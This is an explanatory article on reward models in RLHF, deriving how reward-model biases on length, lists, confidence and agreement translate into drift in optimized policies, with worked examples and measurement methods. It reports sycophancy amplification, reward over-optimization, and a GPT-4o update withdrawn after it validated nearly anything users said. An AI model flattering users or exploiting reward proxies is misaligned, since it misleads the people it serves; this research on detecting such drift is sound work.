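# Do Reward Model Biases Predict How Trained Language Models Change?

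## Reward models, policies and feature drift

A reward model is a program that gives a numerical score to a language model's answer. Developers build one because nobody can write down a rule for what makes a reply to an open question good, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer. The reward model learns from many thousands of these choices, and developers use its scores to change what the language model writes. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and it became widely known through ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on internet text, dealing mostly with style and with preferences that are hard to put into numbers.

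A reward model may learn to give higher scores to longer answers, bullet points, confident wording or agreement with the user, whether or not these make the answer better. Researchers can easily check for such a bias by scoring pairs of answers and comparing the results. It is less clear whether the check predicts how a language model will change in training. If a reward model scores long answers higher in a test, will a language model optimized against it start to write longer answers? If it scores five surface properties higher, which of them will become more common?

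The policy is the language model being optimized. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here, the policy assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The reference policy is the same model before optimization.

### From choices to scores

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives an early and clear version of the recipe. For each Reddit post, the researchers gathered summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the starting policy and human writers. Human evaluators picked the better summary in each pair. The researchers then trained a reward model to predict the log odds that a given summary was the better one, and used reinforcement learning to train the policy to raise the predicted log odds.

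The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. For two answers A and B to one prompt, with scores r(A) and r(B),

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. The predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' scores, so a single score means nothing by itself, and adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A difference of 0 predicts an even split, and a difference of 1.4 predicts that about 80% of raters will choose the higher-scored answer.

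The formula also doesn't represent why a rater chose an answer. If raters pick the longer answer because it is more thorough, training raises the score of whatever the preferred answers have in common, including length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that many different reward functions fit the same preference data equally well, so a property that merely accompanies quality can be indistinguishable from one that contributes to it. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help to tell them apart.

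### Two ways to use a score

The simpler way is best-of-n. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Lambert stresses that this sampling method does not change the model's weights, and he notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often rely on related techniques. Best-of-n also suits experiments because it needs no training run.

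The other way is to change the weights. In reinforcement learning the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scored answers more probable and the low-scored ones less so, over and over. Left unchecked, this can wreck a model. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and floods of special characters among the symptoms. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the training objective becomes

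average reward − τ × KL(policy, reference policy).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average log ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, taken over answers the policy writes. The coefficient τ sets the weight of the penalty. According to Lambert, this penalty is still the most common constraint on the policy in RLHF as of 2026.

Most of the experiments on reward bias use one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) compares each answer's reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward, and limits how far a single update can shift the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces the learned estimate with the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation.

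Papers in this literature use different symbols for the KL weight. Lamparth and colleagues write it as β. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write it as 1/β, so their β grows as the penalty weakens. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses λ, which Lamparth and colleagues use for a deduction from the reward for every hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. From here on, τ means the KL weight, with a smaller τ meaning a weaker penalty, and λ means a length penalty.

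### One prompt, three answers

Suppose a user asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the policy can give only three answers, all with the same content. The short one has 30 tokens and hedges, saying probably not, as far as studies can tell. The middle one has 100 tokens, is friendly, and explains what makes the cracking sound. The long one has 300 tokens, a heading, a bulleted list and no hedging. The reference policy gives them 50%, 35% and 15% of the time, so the average answer is 95 tokens long. The reward model scores them 0.2, 1.0 and 1.6. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic that follows from them is exact.

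Best-of-4 sampling selects the long answer whenever at least one of the four draws is long, which happens 48% of the time. It selects the short answer only when all four draws are short, which happens 6% of the time.

With a KL penalty, training balances each answer's score against its shift from the reference policy. The policy starts equal to the reference policy, so the penalty is zero and training moves probability toward the long answer, which has the highest score. As the long answer rises above its original 15%, its penalty grows. The short answer falls below its original 50% and receives a credit by the same formula. The policy stops changing when all three answers have the same score after penalties and credits. For τ = 1, this happens when the short, middle and long answers have probabilities of 26%, 41% and 32%, each with a net score of about 0.84. The middle answer is then the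 most frequent, even though the long one scores higher. If τ is halved, the long answer becomes the most frequent.

| | Short (30 tokens) | Middle (100) | Long (300) | Average length | Drift in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 35% | 15% | 95 | |
| Best-of-4 | 6% | 46% | 48% | 191 | +96 |
| Best-of-16 | under 1% | 7% | 93% | 285 | +190 |
| KL penalty, τ = 1 | 26% | 41% | 32% | 146 | +51 |
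| KL penalty, τ = 0.5 | 11% | 37% | 52% | 198 | +103 |

(Percentages are rounded.) The two KL rows give the ideal end point, which PPO and GRPO approach in small steps and reach only approximately. If a GRPO group contained one answer of each kind, the first update would push the long answer up with a weight of +1.16, the middle one up with +0.12 and the short one down with −1.28.

Lamparth and colleagues define a feature as any function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number for some interpretable surface property, such as the answer's length in tokens or whether it contains a list. Feature drift is the average of that number over the optimized policy's answers minus its average over the reference policy's answers to the same prompts. The last column of the table gives the drift in length. The long answer is also the only one with a list and the only one without a hedge,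 so under best-of-4 the share of answers with lists and the share without hedges both rose from 15% to 48%. The table doesn't show which of the three properties led to the higher score.

Optimization pressure is how hard the procedure pushes toward high reward. A larger n, a smaller τ or more training steps increase it. The idea is clear enough within one method, and Shapira and colleagues treat n and their β as two ways to control the same pressure. Comparing pressure across methods is harder. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tried KL divergence as a common measure and found that it did not work. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, with even n = 60,000 giving a KL divergence of only about 10 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Reinforcement learning used far more KL to get the same amount of optimization. A policy can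 also drift in directions unrelated to reward, which increases KL without affecting reward. Claims that a best-of-n experiment and a PPO experiment applied "the same pressure" therefore deserve some suspicion.

The two methods also differ in how they respond to the size of the scores, which matters for forecasting. Best-of-n uses only their order, so doubling all three scores in the example leaves the best-of-4 row unchanged. Under a KL penalty, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving τ, so the τ = 1 row becomes the τ = 0.5 row. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that two reward models can rank every possible pair of answers the same way and still produce different policies.

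### What a forecast has to get right

Researchers mostly look for reward biases on static pairs, a fixed set of answer pairs that the optimized policy did not write. They might pair two existing answers of different lengths, or edit only one answer in a pair so that it agrees with the user. The reward gap is the average score of the answers with the feature minus the average score of answers to the same prompts without it. Optimization, though, works on policy samples, the answers the policy produces as it is being optimized.

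The test pairs and the policy's outputs can be very different sets of text. In the example, a static pair made of the short and long answers shows a reward gap of 1.4 whatever the policy. If a reference policy writes the short answer 999 times in a thousand, the long answer once, and the middle one never, best-of-4 would return the long answer about four times in a thousand. Average length would rise by less than one token, so there would be almost no drift even though the scorer is the same and the reward gap is large. In Lamparth and colleagues' formal account, a reward model's reliance on a feature is a statistic of the reward model, the chosen features and the set of answers used to compute it, so a new set of answers gives a new value. The reverse mismatch also occurs, when the policy produces something that none of the test pairs contained.

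Reward model biases measured on static pairs can predict changes in policy samples to different degrees, and distinguishing these degrees makes published results easier to interpret.

The most basic prediction to draw from a reward model's bias is whether the average of a feature will go up or down. Shapira and colleagues tested this by sorting prompts by whether answers that agreed with a user's mistake got higher or lower reward than answers that corrected it. They then checked whether best-of-n raised the rate of agreement in the first group and lowered it in the second. Predicting the correct direction is useful, but guessing would also be right half the time.

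Predicting rankings is more demanding. A developer choosing between two reward models would want to know which will lengthen answers more, and a developer with only one would want to know whether length or agreement will grow more. Features are hard to rank against each other because they are measured in different units, and there is no natural way to compare forty extra tokens with a five-point rise in the share of agreeing answers.

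The size of the drift, in tokens or percentage points, is the hardest thing to forecast. A static test cannot predict it alone. In the table, the same reward model with the same scores produced a drift of 51 to 190 tokens, depending on n and τ. A forecast of size needs the optimization pressure, the scale of the scores and the spread of answers in the reference policy. Other factors matter in a real training run, including the model's capacity and the details of the optimization procedure, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. The paper describes a distortion in preference data caused by the raters' state, and adds that nobody has yet measured the size of this effect in a real RLHF system.

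### Drift is not the same as damage

A longer answer can be a better one. Lambert observes that on Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' replies, average users often prefer longer and more complete replies. He gives the example of Starling Beta, a model from March 2024 whose developers fine-tuned an existing chat model with a reward model and PPO. Its answers became longer, it rose ten places on Arena, and in his judgement the added length helped the people rating it. Judged by token counts alone, the change would have looked like a bias the policy had learned.

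Quality measures can also miss harmful drift. In *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert describes a GPT-4o update that OpenAI shipped on April 25, 2025 and withdrew three days later, after the model had begun to validate nearly anything a user told it. The new version had done well on offline benchmarks, and users had preferred it in live comparison tests. Some expert testers thought it felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked agreement with the user.

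Measuring harm on its own has a longer history. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the regime in which raising the proxy reward (the score that the optimizer works on) lowers the true reward. Finding that regime requires a measure of the true reward, and human labels are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train much smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the policy against only the small models. The small model's score kept climbing, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Such a curve can show a developer when to stop optimizing, but not whether the answers became longer or more confident along the way.

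When Lamparth and colleagues judge an attempt to remove a bias, they ask separately whether the correction moved the policy along some other unwanted feature and whether true reward rose, fell or stayed level. Any combination is possible. For example, a correction can lower true reward without moving the policy along any other unwanted feature, or it can give the policy a new habit without measurably lowering quality.

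## The mathematics of how a reward preference moves a policy

The percentages in the knuckle-cracking example come from a formula that holds for any reward model and any reference policy. It gives the policy that KL-penalized training would reach if the training worked perfectly, and a little algebra then gives the drift of any feature. Shapira and colleagues worked out most of the formula's consequences while studying sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistake, but their results apply to any feature with a bounded range.

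### The policy that training approaches

Take a single prompt. Training has to find a probability π(y) for every possible answer y that maximizes

Σ π(y) r(y) − τ Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

while the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for maximizing something under a constraint. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing. The gain from adding a little probability to an answer, r(y) − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − τ, must therefore be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

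log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/τ + a constant,

and since the probabilities have to add up to 1, the constant is fixed too:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z, where Z = E_ref[exp(r/τ)].

E_ref means the average over answers that the reference policy writes. So training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/τ) and divides by the average multiplier, Z. In the knuckle example with τ = 1, the multipliers are 1.22 for the short answer, 2.72 for the middle one and 4.95 for the long one. Multiplying 50%, 35% and 15% by these numbers and dividing by Z = 2.31 gives the 26%, 41% and 32% in the table. All three answers ended up with a net score of 0.84, which is log Z.

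*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as a kind of Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/τ) in place of the likelihood. The prior still affects the result after training, so an answer with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability, however high its score.

No other policy does as well. Taking logs of the formula gives r(y) = τ log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z, and substituting this into the objective cancels the reference policy. What remains, for any policy π, is

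objective(π) = τ log Z − τ KL(π, π*).

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. So π* is the unique best policy, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly τ times its KL divergence from π*. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) and Shapira and colleagues both prove this.

### Drift is a covariance

Let f be a feature, such as length in tokens. Its average under the trained policy is E_ref[f · exp(r/τ)] / Z. Subtracting its average under the reference policy leaves

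drift in f = Cov_ref(f, exp(r/τ)) / Z.

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when high values of one tend to come with high values of the other. For length in the knuckle example, the average product is 336 and the product of the averages is 95 × 2.31 = 219. The covariance is therefore 117, and dividing it by 2.31 gives the drift of 51 tokens in the table.

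The identity is exact, regardless of why a feature and the score are related. Answers get longer if the reference policy's long answers tend to get large multipliers, whether the reward model responds to length itself or to something that long answers happen to contain.

When τ is large, exp(r/τ) is close to 1 + r/τ, and the formula reduces to

drift in f ≈ Cov_ref(f, r) / τ.

This approximation needs only the scores and feature values of some answers from the reference policy. In the knuckle example the covariance is about 44, so the approximation gives 4.4 tokens at τ = 10 (the exact value is 4.5), 44 at τ = 1 (exact 51) and 89 at τ = 0.5 (exact 103).

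The approximation underestimates the drift because the covariance changes as the policy changes. Shapira and colleagues show that as 1/τ increases, the average of f changes at a rate equal to the covariance of f and r under the current policy. In the example, that rate rises from 44 tokens per unit of 1/τ at the start to 54 at τ = 1, because the long answer, rare at first, becomes more common and the policy's answers vary more in length. A covariance measured on the reference policy's answers therefore gives only the initial rate of change.

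With many prompts, if the average of the covariances computed within each prompt is positive, the feature becomes more common overall, at least when the pressure is weak enough. The theorem gives no threshold for how weak it must be.

### Yes/no features and the factor p(1−p)

Many features of interest are either present or absent: an answer contains a list or it doesn't, and it agrees with the user or it doesn't. Let p be the share of the reference policy's answers with the feature. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/τ) among answers with the feature, and m₀ the average among the rest. The covariance formula becomes

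drift in share = p(1−p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

and under weak pressure it becomes p(1−p) times the reward gap, divided by τ. This is the mathematical case for measuring reward gaps at all. If pressure is weak, and someone measures the gap on the reference policy's own answers, its sign gives the direction of drift.

The factor p(1−p) is largest, at 0.25, when half the answers have the feature, and is about 0.01 when 1% or 99% of them do. When nearly all the answers have the feature, or nearly all lack it, training has almost no variation to act on. Shapira and colleagues apply this to sycophancy. If a model is sure enough of a fact that it hardly ever endorses a user's error about it, a reward that favours agreement barely changes its answers to that prompt. The same reward gap has a much larger effect on a question where the model sometimes endorses the error and sometimes doesn't.

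A low p gives less protection under strong pressure, because Z also depends on p. Rearranging the formula shows that the odds of the feature after training equal the odds before training times m₁/m₀. Suppose every answer with the feature scores exactly 2 points more than every answer without it, and τ = 0.5. Then the odds grow by a factor of e⁴, about 55. A share of 50% rises to 98%, and a share of 0.1% rises to about 5%. The second change is small in percentage points, but users see the behaviour about fifty times as often.

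### Best-of-n

Best-of-n has a similar identity. Let U(y) be the reward quantile of an answer, which is the probability that a fresh answer from the reference policy scores no higher than y. For y to be the winner, one of the n draws has to be y and the other n − 1 have to score no higher. There are n ways for this to happen, so the probability that y wins is n · π_ref(y) · U(y)^(n−1), and

drift in f = n · Cov_ref(f, U^(n−1)).

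With best-of-n sampling, the multiplier is n · U^(n−1) instead of exp(r/τ)/Z. It depends only on an answer's rank and is never more than n, which is why best-of-4 could lift a one-in-a-thousand answer only to about four in a thousand. The proof assumes that draws never tie for the top score. The knuckle example breaks this assumption because it has only three possible answers, so the policy often draws the same one twice. For that example, one has to count the draws directly.

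For a yes/no feature and n = 2, the identity gives a drift of 2p(1−p)(q − ½), where q is the chance that a random answer with the feature outscores a random answer without it.

The cap on the multiplier also limits how far best-of-n can get from the reference policy. The usual formula for its KL divergence, log n − (n−1)/n, gives about 10 nats at n = 60,000, the figure that Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives this formula as an upper bound, and the true value can be far lower. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a case where the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. A policy with two equally likely answers behaves like this, because the divergence levels off once best-of-n almost always returns the better one. In the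 knuckle example, best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.57, and the formula gives 1.84. The formula overstates how far best-of-n has moved a policy when the policy has few distinct answers to a prompt.

### An example where the average misleads

The weak-pressure result makes it tempting to measure the reward gap and stop there. Here is a case where that goes wrong.

Half of the reference policy's answers to some prompt have a feature, and their scores are normally distributed with mean −0.2 and standard deviation 2. The other half have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward gap for the feature is −0.2, so one would expect training to make the feature rarer.

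If the reward r is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s, the average of exp(r/τ) is exp(μ/τ + s²/(2τ²)). The odds of the feature therefore change by a factor of exp(−0.2/τ + 1.5/τ²). The negative term comes from the gap in means and the positive term from the difference in spread. As τ shrinks, the positive term grows faster and eventually outweighs the negative one.

| Procedure | Share with the feature |
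|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.500 |
| KL penalty, 1/τ = 0.05 | 0.498 |
| KL penalty, 1/τ = 0.5 | 0.568 |
| KL penalty, 1/τ = 1 | 0.786 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.482 |
| Best-of-3 | 0.516 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.554 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.80 |

The reward gap predicts the right direction only until 1/τ reaches about 0.13, and in that range the feature's share falls by at most 0.2 percentage points. After that the feature becomes more common, and at 1/τ = 1 nearly four in five answers have it. Best-of-2 lowers the share because a random answer with the feature beats a random answer without it only 46% of the time, but with three draws the share is above half.

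The cause is the upper tail of the scores. About 5.5% of answers with the feature score above 3, compared with 0.13% of the others, a ratio of about 40 to 1. These answers hardly affect the average, but selection for high scores mostly picks from them. The wider spread also produces more very low-scoring answers with the feature, but selection would rarely have picked those anyway, so lowering their scores further has almost no effect.

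This also makes it hard to forecast from samples. At τ = 1, the trained policy's answers with the feature have an average score of 3.8. Only about 2% of the reference policy's answers with the feature score that high. Shapira and colleagues drew 64 answers of each kind per prompt, and a sample of that size would contain only one or two such answers. Even the reward gap would be uncertain, since its standard error would be 0.28, more than the gap itself.

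The tail can also work in the other direction. In a counterexample from Shapira and colleagues, every answer with the feature scores 1, and answers without it score 0, except for a rare few that score R. If 1% of the answers without the feature score 10, the reward gap is +0.9, a strong preference for the feature, and weak pressure does make it more common. But at τ = 1 the rare answers have a multiplier of about 22,000, and if half of the answers had the feature at the start, only about 1% have it at the end. A test on static pairs would show a bias toward the feature, even though training at τ = 1 would almost eliminate it.

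### A feature that drifts without affecting the score

A feature's drift depends on its covariance with the score, so a feature can drift even if the reward model doesn't use it. In the simplest model of this, the features have a joint normal distribution and the score is a weighted sum of them. Lamparth and colleagues use this model for most of their worked cases.

Suppose the reference policy's features follow N(0, Σ), where Σ is the matrix of their variances and covariances, and the reward is r = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … with a coefficient for each feature. Multiplying the normal density by exp(r/τ) and completing the square gives another normal distribution, N(Σc/τ, Σ). The spread stays the same and the average moves by

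drift = Σc / τ.

Since Σ doesn't change along the way, the rate of drift is constant, and the weak-pressure formula is exact at every τ.

Now take two features, length and stated confidence, each scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the reference policy. Suppose their correlation is 0.5, and the reward model adds 1 point for each standard deviation of length and nothing for confidence. At τ = 1, average length rises by 1 standard deviation and average confidence by 0.5. Confidence rises because the policy lengthens its answers by producing more of the long answers it already wrote, and those tended to be more confident.

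A feature can also grow when the reward model penalizes it. Suppose the reward model subtracts 0.3 points for each unit of confidence. Length now rises by 0.85, and confidence still rises by 0.2. Researchers who edited an answer's confidence but not its length would find the 0.3 penalty and expect confidence to fall. Researchers who compared the confident and hesitant answers that the policy naturally writes would find a positive covariance of 0.2 between confidence and reward, which gives the drift. Edited pairs are the better test of what the reward model responds to, but they predict the policy's change less well.

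The reference policy matters as much as the reward model here. If length and confidence were uncorrelated in the reference policy, the same scores would lower confidence by 0.3. A developer who corrects the reward for length also changes the drift of every feature correlated with length. Lamparth and colleagues use this model to prove that one cannot tell from static scores whether a correction is successful or harmful.

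In this model, best-of-n moves the averages in the same direction, though by different amounts. The averages of normally distributed features change in proportion to their covariance with the score, whatever method raises the score. When length alone earns reward, best-of-4 raises average length by about 1.03 standard deviations and average confidence by about 0.51. The order of the features by size of change is therefore the same under both methods, but the tail example shows that this is not true in general.

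### Where the reward gap comes from

The formulas so far take the scores as given. Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap back to the raters' choices. They note that when a program checks the answers, for instance by running unit tests on code, a gap that favours wrong answers means the program's specification is faulty. A learned reward model, however, is supposed to reproduce people's preferences, so a gap in its scores can accurately reflect what the raters preferred.

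Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two answers' scores is the log odds that raters prefer one to the other. Call a pair mixed if one answer has the feature and the other doesn't. If the reward model has unlimited data and the raters' choices fit the formula, then for each prompt

reward gap = average over mixed pairs of log[P / (1 − P)],

where P is the probability that raters prefer the answer with the feature. The sign of this average decides the sign of the gap, and under weak pressure it also decides the direction of drift. It describes the raters on one prompt at a time. Raters who favour agreement can produce a positive average on a prompt that defends a claim and on a prompt that attacks it, so collecting data from both sides of a debate won't remove the bias.

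The average log odds depend on how strongly raters favor one answer in each comparison, as well as on how often the feature wins. Shapira and colleagues prove that raters can prefer the agreeing answer almost all the time and still produce a negative reward gap, because a few very lopsided losses can outweigh many mild wins. Suppose 85% of agreeing answers each beat a correcting answer 60% of the time, and the other 15%, perhaps because they endorse something dangerous, win only 5% of the time. Agreement then wins 52% of comparisons, but the average log odds are −0.10.

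In this example, the reward gap is negative, so very weak pressure slightly reduces agreement. But the 85% of agreeing answers that offer mild support all score 0.4 points above the correcting ones. If half of the reference policy's answers agree with the user, best-of-2 raises that share to 67.5%, and training with τ = 1 raises it to 56%. The few terrible answers pull the average down, but selection drops them. A feature whose average reward is low because of a few bad answers can therefore become more common under pressure, even if none of its answers score unusually high.

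Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, which requires log odds to add, so the log odds of D beating A must equal the log odds of D beating C plus those of C beating A. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers where this fails. The other two comparisons imply that A should beat D about 4% of the time, but it does so 12.6% of the time. In this example, the average log odds on mixed pairs are +0.32, but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07.

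They also prove that the link holds if the misfit is small enough. The gap is at least the average log odds minus an allowance for error. This allowance grows with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs and as the probabilities get closer to 0 or 1. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the model is off by 2 percentage points on average, the allowance is 0.22, which is the log odds of a 55.5% preference. A bias stronger than this guarantees a positive gap, but a weaker one could disappear in the fitting.

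Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters would favour agreement. Raters may prefer an answer that feels supportive even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the belief and prefer the answer that confirms it. If the second explanation matters much, the bias should be weaker when the people rating the answers didn't write the prompts. They present this as a conjecture and do not test it.

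### What the formulas assume

The KL-penalty results describe an ideal training run that reaches the exact optimum, with a policy that can represent any distribution over answers and a reward model that stays fixed.

PPO and GRPO stop short of that optimum, and the shortfall identity helps show how much this matters. Suppose a training run ends with an objective 0.02 below the maximum. At τ = 1, its KL divergence from π* is 0.02, and Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much two distributions with a small KL divergence can differ, puts the share of responses with any yes/no feature within 10 percentage points of the formula's value. At τ = 0.1, the same shortfall allows a divergence of 0.2 and an error of up to 32 percentage points. So when the KL penalty is weak, a policy can have a nearly optimal objective and still show a feature much more or less often than π* does. The effective KL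 weight can also differ from τ, because many PPO implementations divide the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this multiplies the effective KL weight by that standard deviation, which changes as the policy does.

Unlimited capacity means that the policy can change its answers to one prompt without affecting its answers to any other. But a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt. If training makes it write longer answers to cooking questions, its answers about tax law may get longer too, even where the formula gives no drift. Covariances measured separately for each prompt would not show this.

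The reward model is usually fixed during a run, but developers revise it between runs. Lamparth and colleagues argue that they have to, because nobody can specify a learned reward for open-ended questions correctly in one attempt. Each revision changes the scores, and if the next run starts from the newly trained policy, the reference policy changes too. The covariances then have to be recomputed from the new policy's answers. The link to raters also assumes that the reward model learned from unlimited data. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that finite data, limited models and over-optimization could alter the effects they predict.

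The best-of-n identity assumes much less, because it doesn't depend on reaching an optimum or on the network's capacity. Best-of-n is therefore a cleaner setting for testing whether a measured preference predicts drift, and Shapira and colleagues used it to test the sign of the reward gap.

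## How preferences and drift are measured and compared

To test whether a reward model's preferences predict drift, researchers must measure the preferences in the reward model and the drift in the policy's answers. There are several ways to measure each, and they can disagree. For example, two reasonable measures of whether a reward model favours long answers can have opposite signs.

### Win rates on edited pairs

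The simplest measure of a preference is a win rate. Researchers take pairs of answers in which one has more of some feature, and count how often the reward model scores that answer higher. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured this rate for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, with 100 pairs for each.

The two answers in a pair were meant to differ only in the feature. GPT-4o wrote an answer and then rewrote it to add the feature, for example by making it longer. Any rewrite also changes small things such as word choice, so comparing it with the original would mix the effect of the feature with the effect of rewriting. GPT-4o therefore rewrote the rewrite to remove the feature, and the two rewritten versions were compared. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

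The four reward models in the study picked the longer answer 60.1% of the time on average, while the human majority picked it 33.7% of the time. The models picked the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for the human majority. They picked the answer with more list formatting 89.5% of the time, but people picked it about as often, so a high rate can match what raters like.

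Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how often a model and the human majority chose different answers from a pair. They call this miscalibration, but it is unrelated to the calibration of stated confidence described below. It averaged 39.4% over the five features and exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon. The models chose the more agreeable answer only slightly less often than people did, but often on different pairs, so they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of the pairs for that feature.

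Part of that disagreement is noise in the human votes. The paper's agreement rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so three raters choosing between the two responses at random would average 75%. The actual rate was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. The comparison is rough because raters could also vote for a tie, but no reward model could be expected to match such noisy votes on every pair.

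The edits weren't perfectly clean either. In the paper's example of added length, the longer version is also more hedged and has more jargon. It turns a plain statement that exercise reduces stress into a claim about what people "may experience". For lists, the appendix gives the sycophancy instruction, to remove language that agrees with the user, as the second rewriting instruction. This may be a copying error, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, both versions may have kept their lists.

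A win rate also doesn't measure the size of the preference. Suppose every answer with a feature scores 0.01 more than every answer without it, and half of the reference policy's answers have the feature. The win rate is 100%. Best-of-2 would raise the feature's share from 50% to 75%, but KL-penalized training at τ = 1 would raise it only to about 50.25%.

### Reward gaps

The reward gap measures the size of a reward model's preference. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, measured it between two edited versions of each answer, one with the feature and one without. They used three rewriting models from different companies to reduce the chance of mistaking one rewriter's quirk for a preference of the reward model.

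A reward model's measured preference for a feature depends on the prompts. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B favoured only bold text among seven formatting features. On 64 prompts asking for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. A developer who measured only the broad average would forecast no growth in lists, which could be wrong for how-to requests.

The gap also depends on the scale of the scores, which differs between reward models. A gap of 0.5 is large if scores for answers to the same prompt usually differ by 0.2, and small if they usually differ by 5. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of scores within a prompt helps when comparing reward models. Forecasting the effect of a KL penalty still requires the undivided gap, because τ is in the same units as the scores.

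### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

Researchers can sample answers instead of editing them, and compute the correlation between a feature and the reward. Suppose they have two answers to each of two prompts, where prompt A is a quick factual question and prompt B asks for an essay.

| Answer | Length in tokens | Reward | Reward with 1 point added on prompt A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, shorter | 100 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
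| Prompt A, longer | 200 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Prompt B, shorter | 400 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Prompt B, longer | 500 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The pooled correlation between length and reward across all four answers is +0.87. Within each prompt, the correlation is −1 because the longer answer scores lower. The pooled correlation is positive only because the essay prompt gets longer answers and higher scores than the factual one.

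The policy has to answer whatever prompt it gets, so it can't replace a short answer to prompt A with a long answer to prompt B. If the reference policy writes each prompt's two answers equally often, best-of-2 shortens the average answer by 25 tokens, and a KL penalty with τ = 1 shortens it by 5. Both changes are in the direction given by the within-prompt figure and opposite to the one given by the pooled figure.

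The last column adds a point to both scores on prompt A. This does not affect training, which depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, but it lowers the pooled correlation from +0.87 to −0.32. Raters never compare answers to different prompts, so their choices do not determine how high the scores on one prompt are relative to another. A pooled correlation partly measures these arbitrary differences. One published correction method removed the pooled correlation but left a strong one within prompts.

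Within-prompt correlation has its own weaknesses. With two answers per prompt, it is always +1 or −1 unless there's a tie, so estimating it for a single prompt takes many samples. It also gives every prompt equal weight, however much the answers vary. Suppose the correlation between length and reward is +1 on one prompt, where the standard deviations are 5 tokens and 0.1 points, and −0.5 on another, where they are 150 tokens and 0.5 points. The average correlation is +0.25, but the average covariance is −18.5, so training would shorten answers. Within-prompt covariance is therefore better for forecasting drift.

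### Linear reliance

Features tend to occur together, and Lamparth and colleagues use a measure that handles several at once. Write an answer's features as a column of numbers Φ and its reward as R. The linear reliance is

g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[ΦR],

where E is the average over a chosen set of answers. E[ΦR] contains the average product of each feature with the reward. E[ΦΦᵀ] is a table of the average products of every pair of features, and multiplying by its inverse separates the features from one another. The entries of g are the coefficients of the weighted sum of features that comes closest to the reward.

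In the last section's example with length and a penalty on confidence, g on the reference policy's answers is (1, −0.3), the same as the reward model's coefficients. E[ΦR] is (0.85, 0.2), the same as the drift at τ = 1. So when the features average zero, as they do here, E[ΦR] is the part of the formula that predicts how the policy changes.

The value of g depends on both the reward model and the set of answers. In the four-answer example, with length in hundreds of tokens as the only feature, g is 0.43 on all four answers, 0.52 on prompt A's and 0.41 on prompt B's. Longer answers score lower on both prompts, but all three values are positive because the formula has no constant term and doesn't adjust for differences between prompts. Lamparth and colleagues also define a centred version, which first subtracts each prompt's average from the features and the rewards. It gives −0.2 here, and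 adding a point to every score on prompt A doesn't change it.

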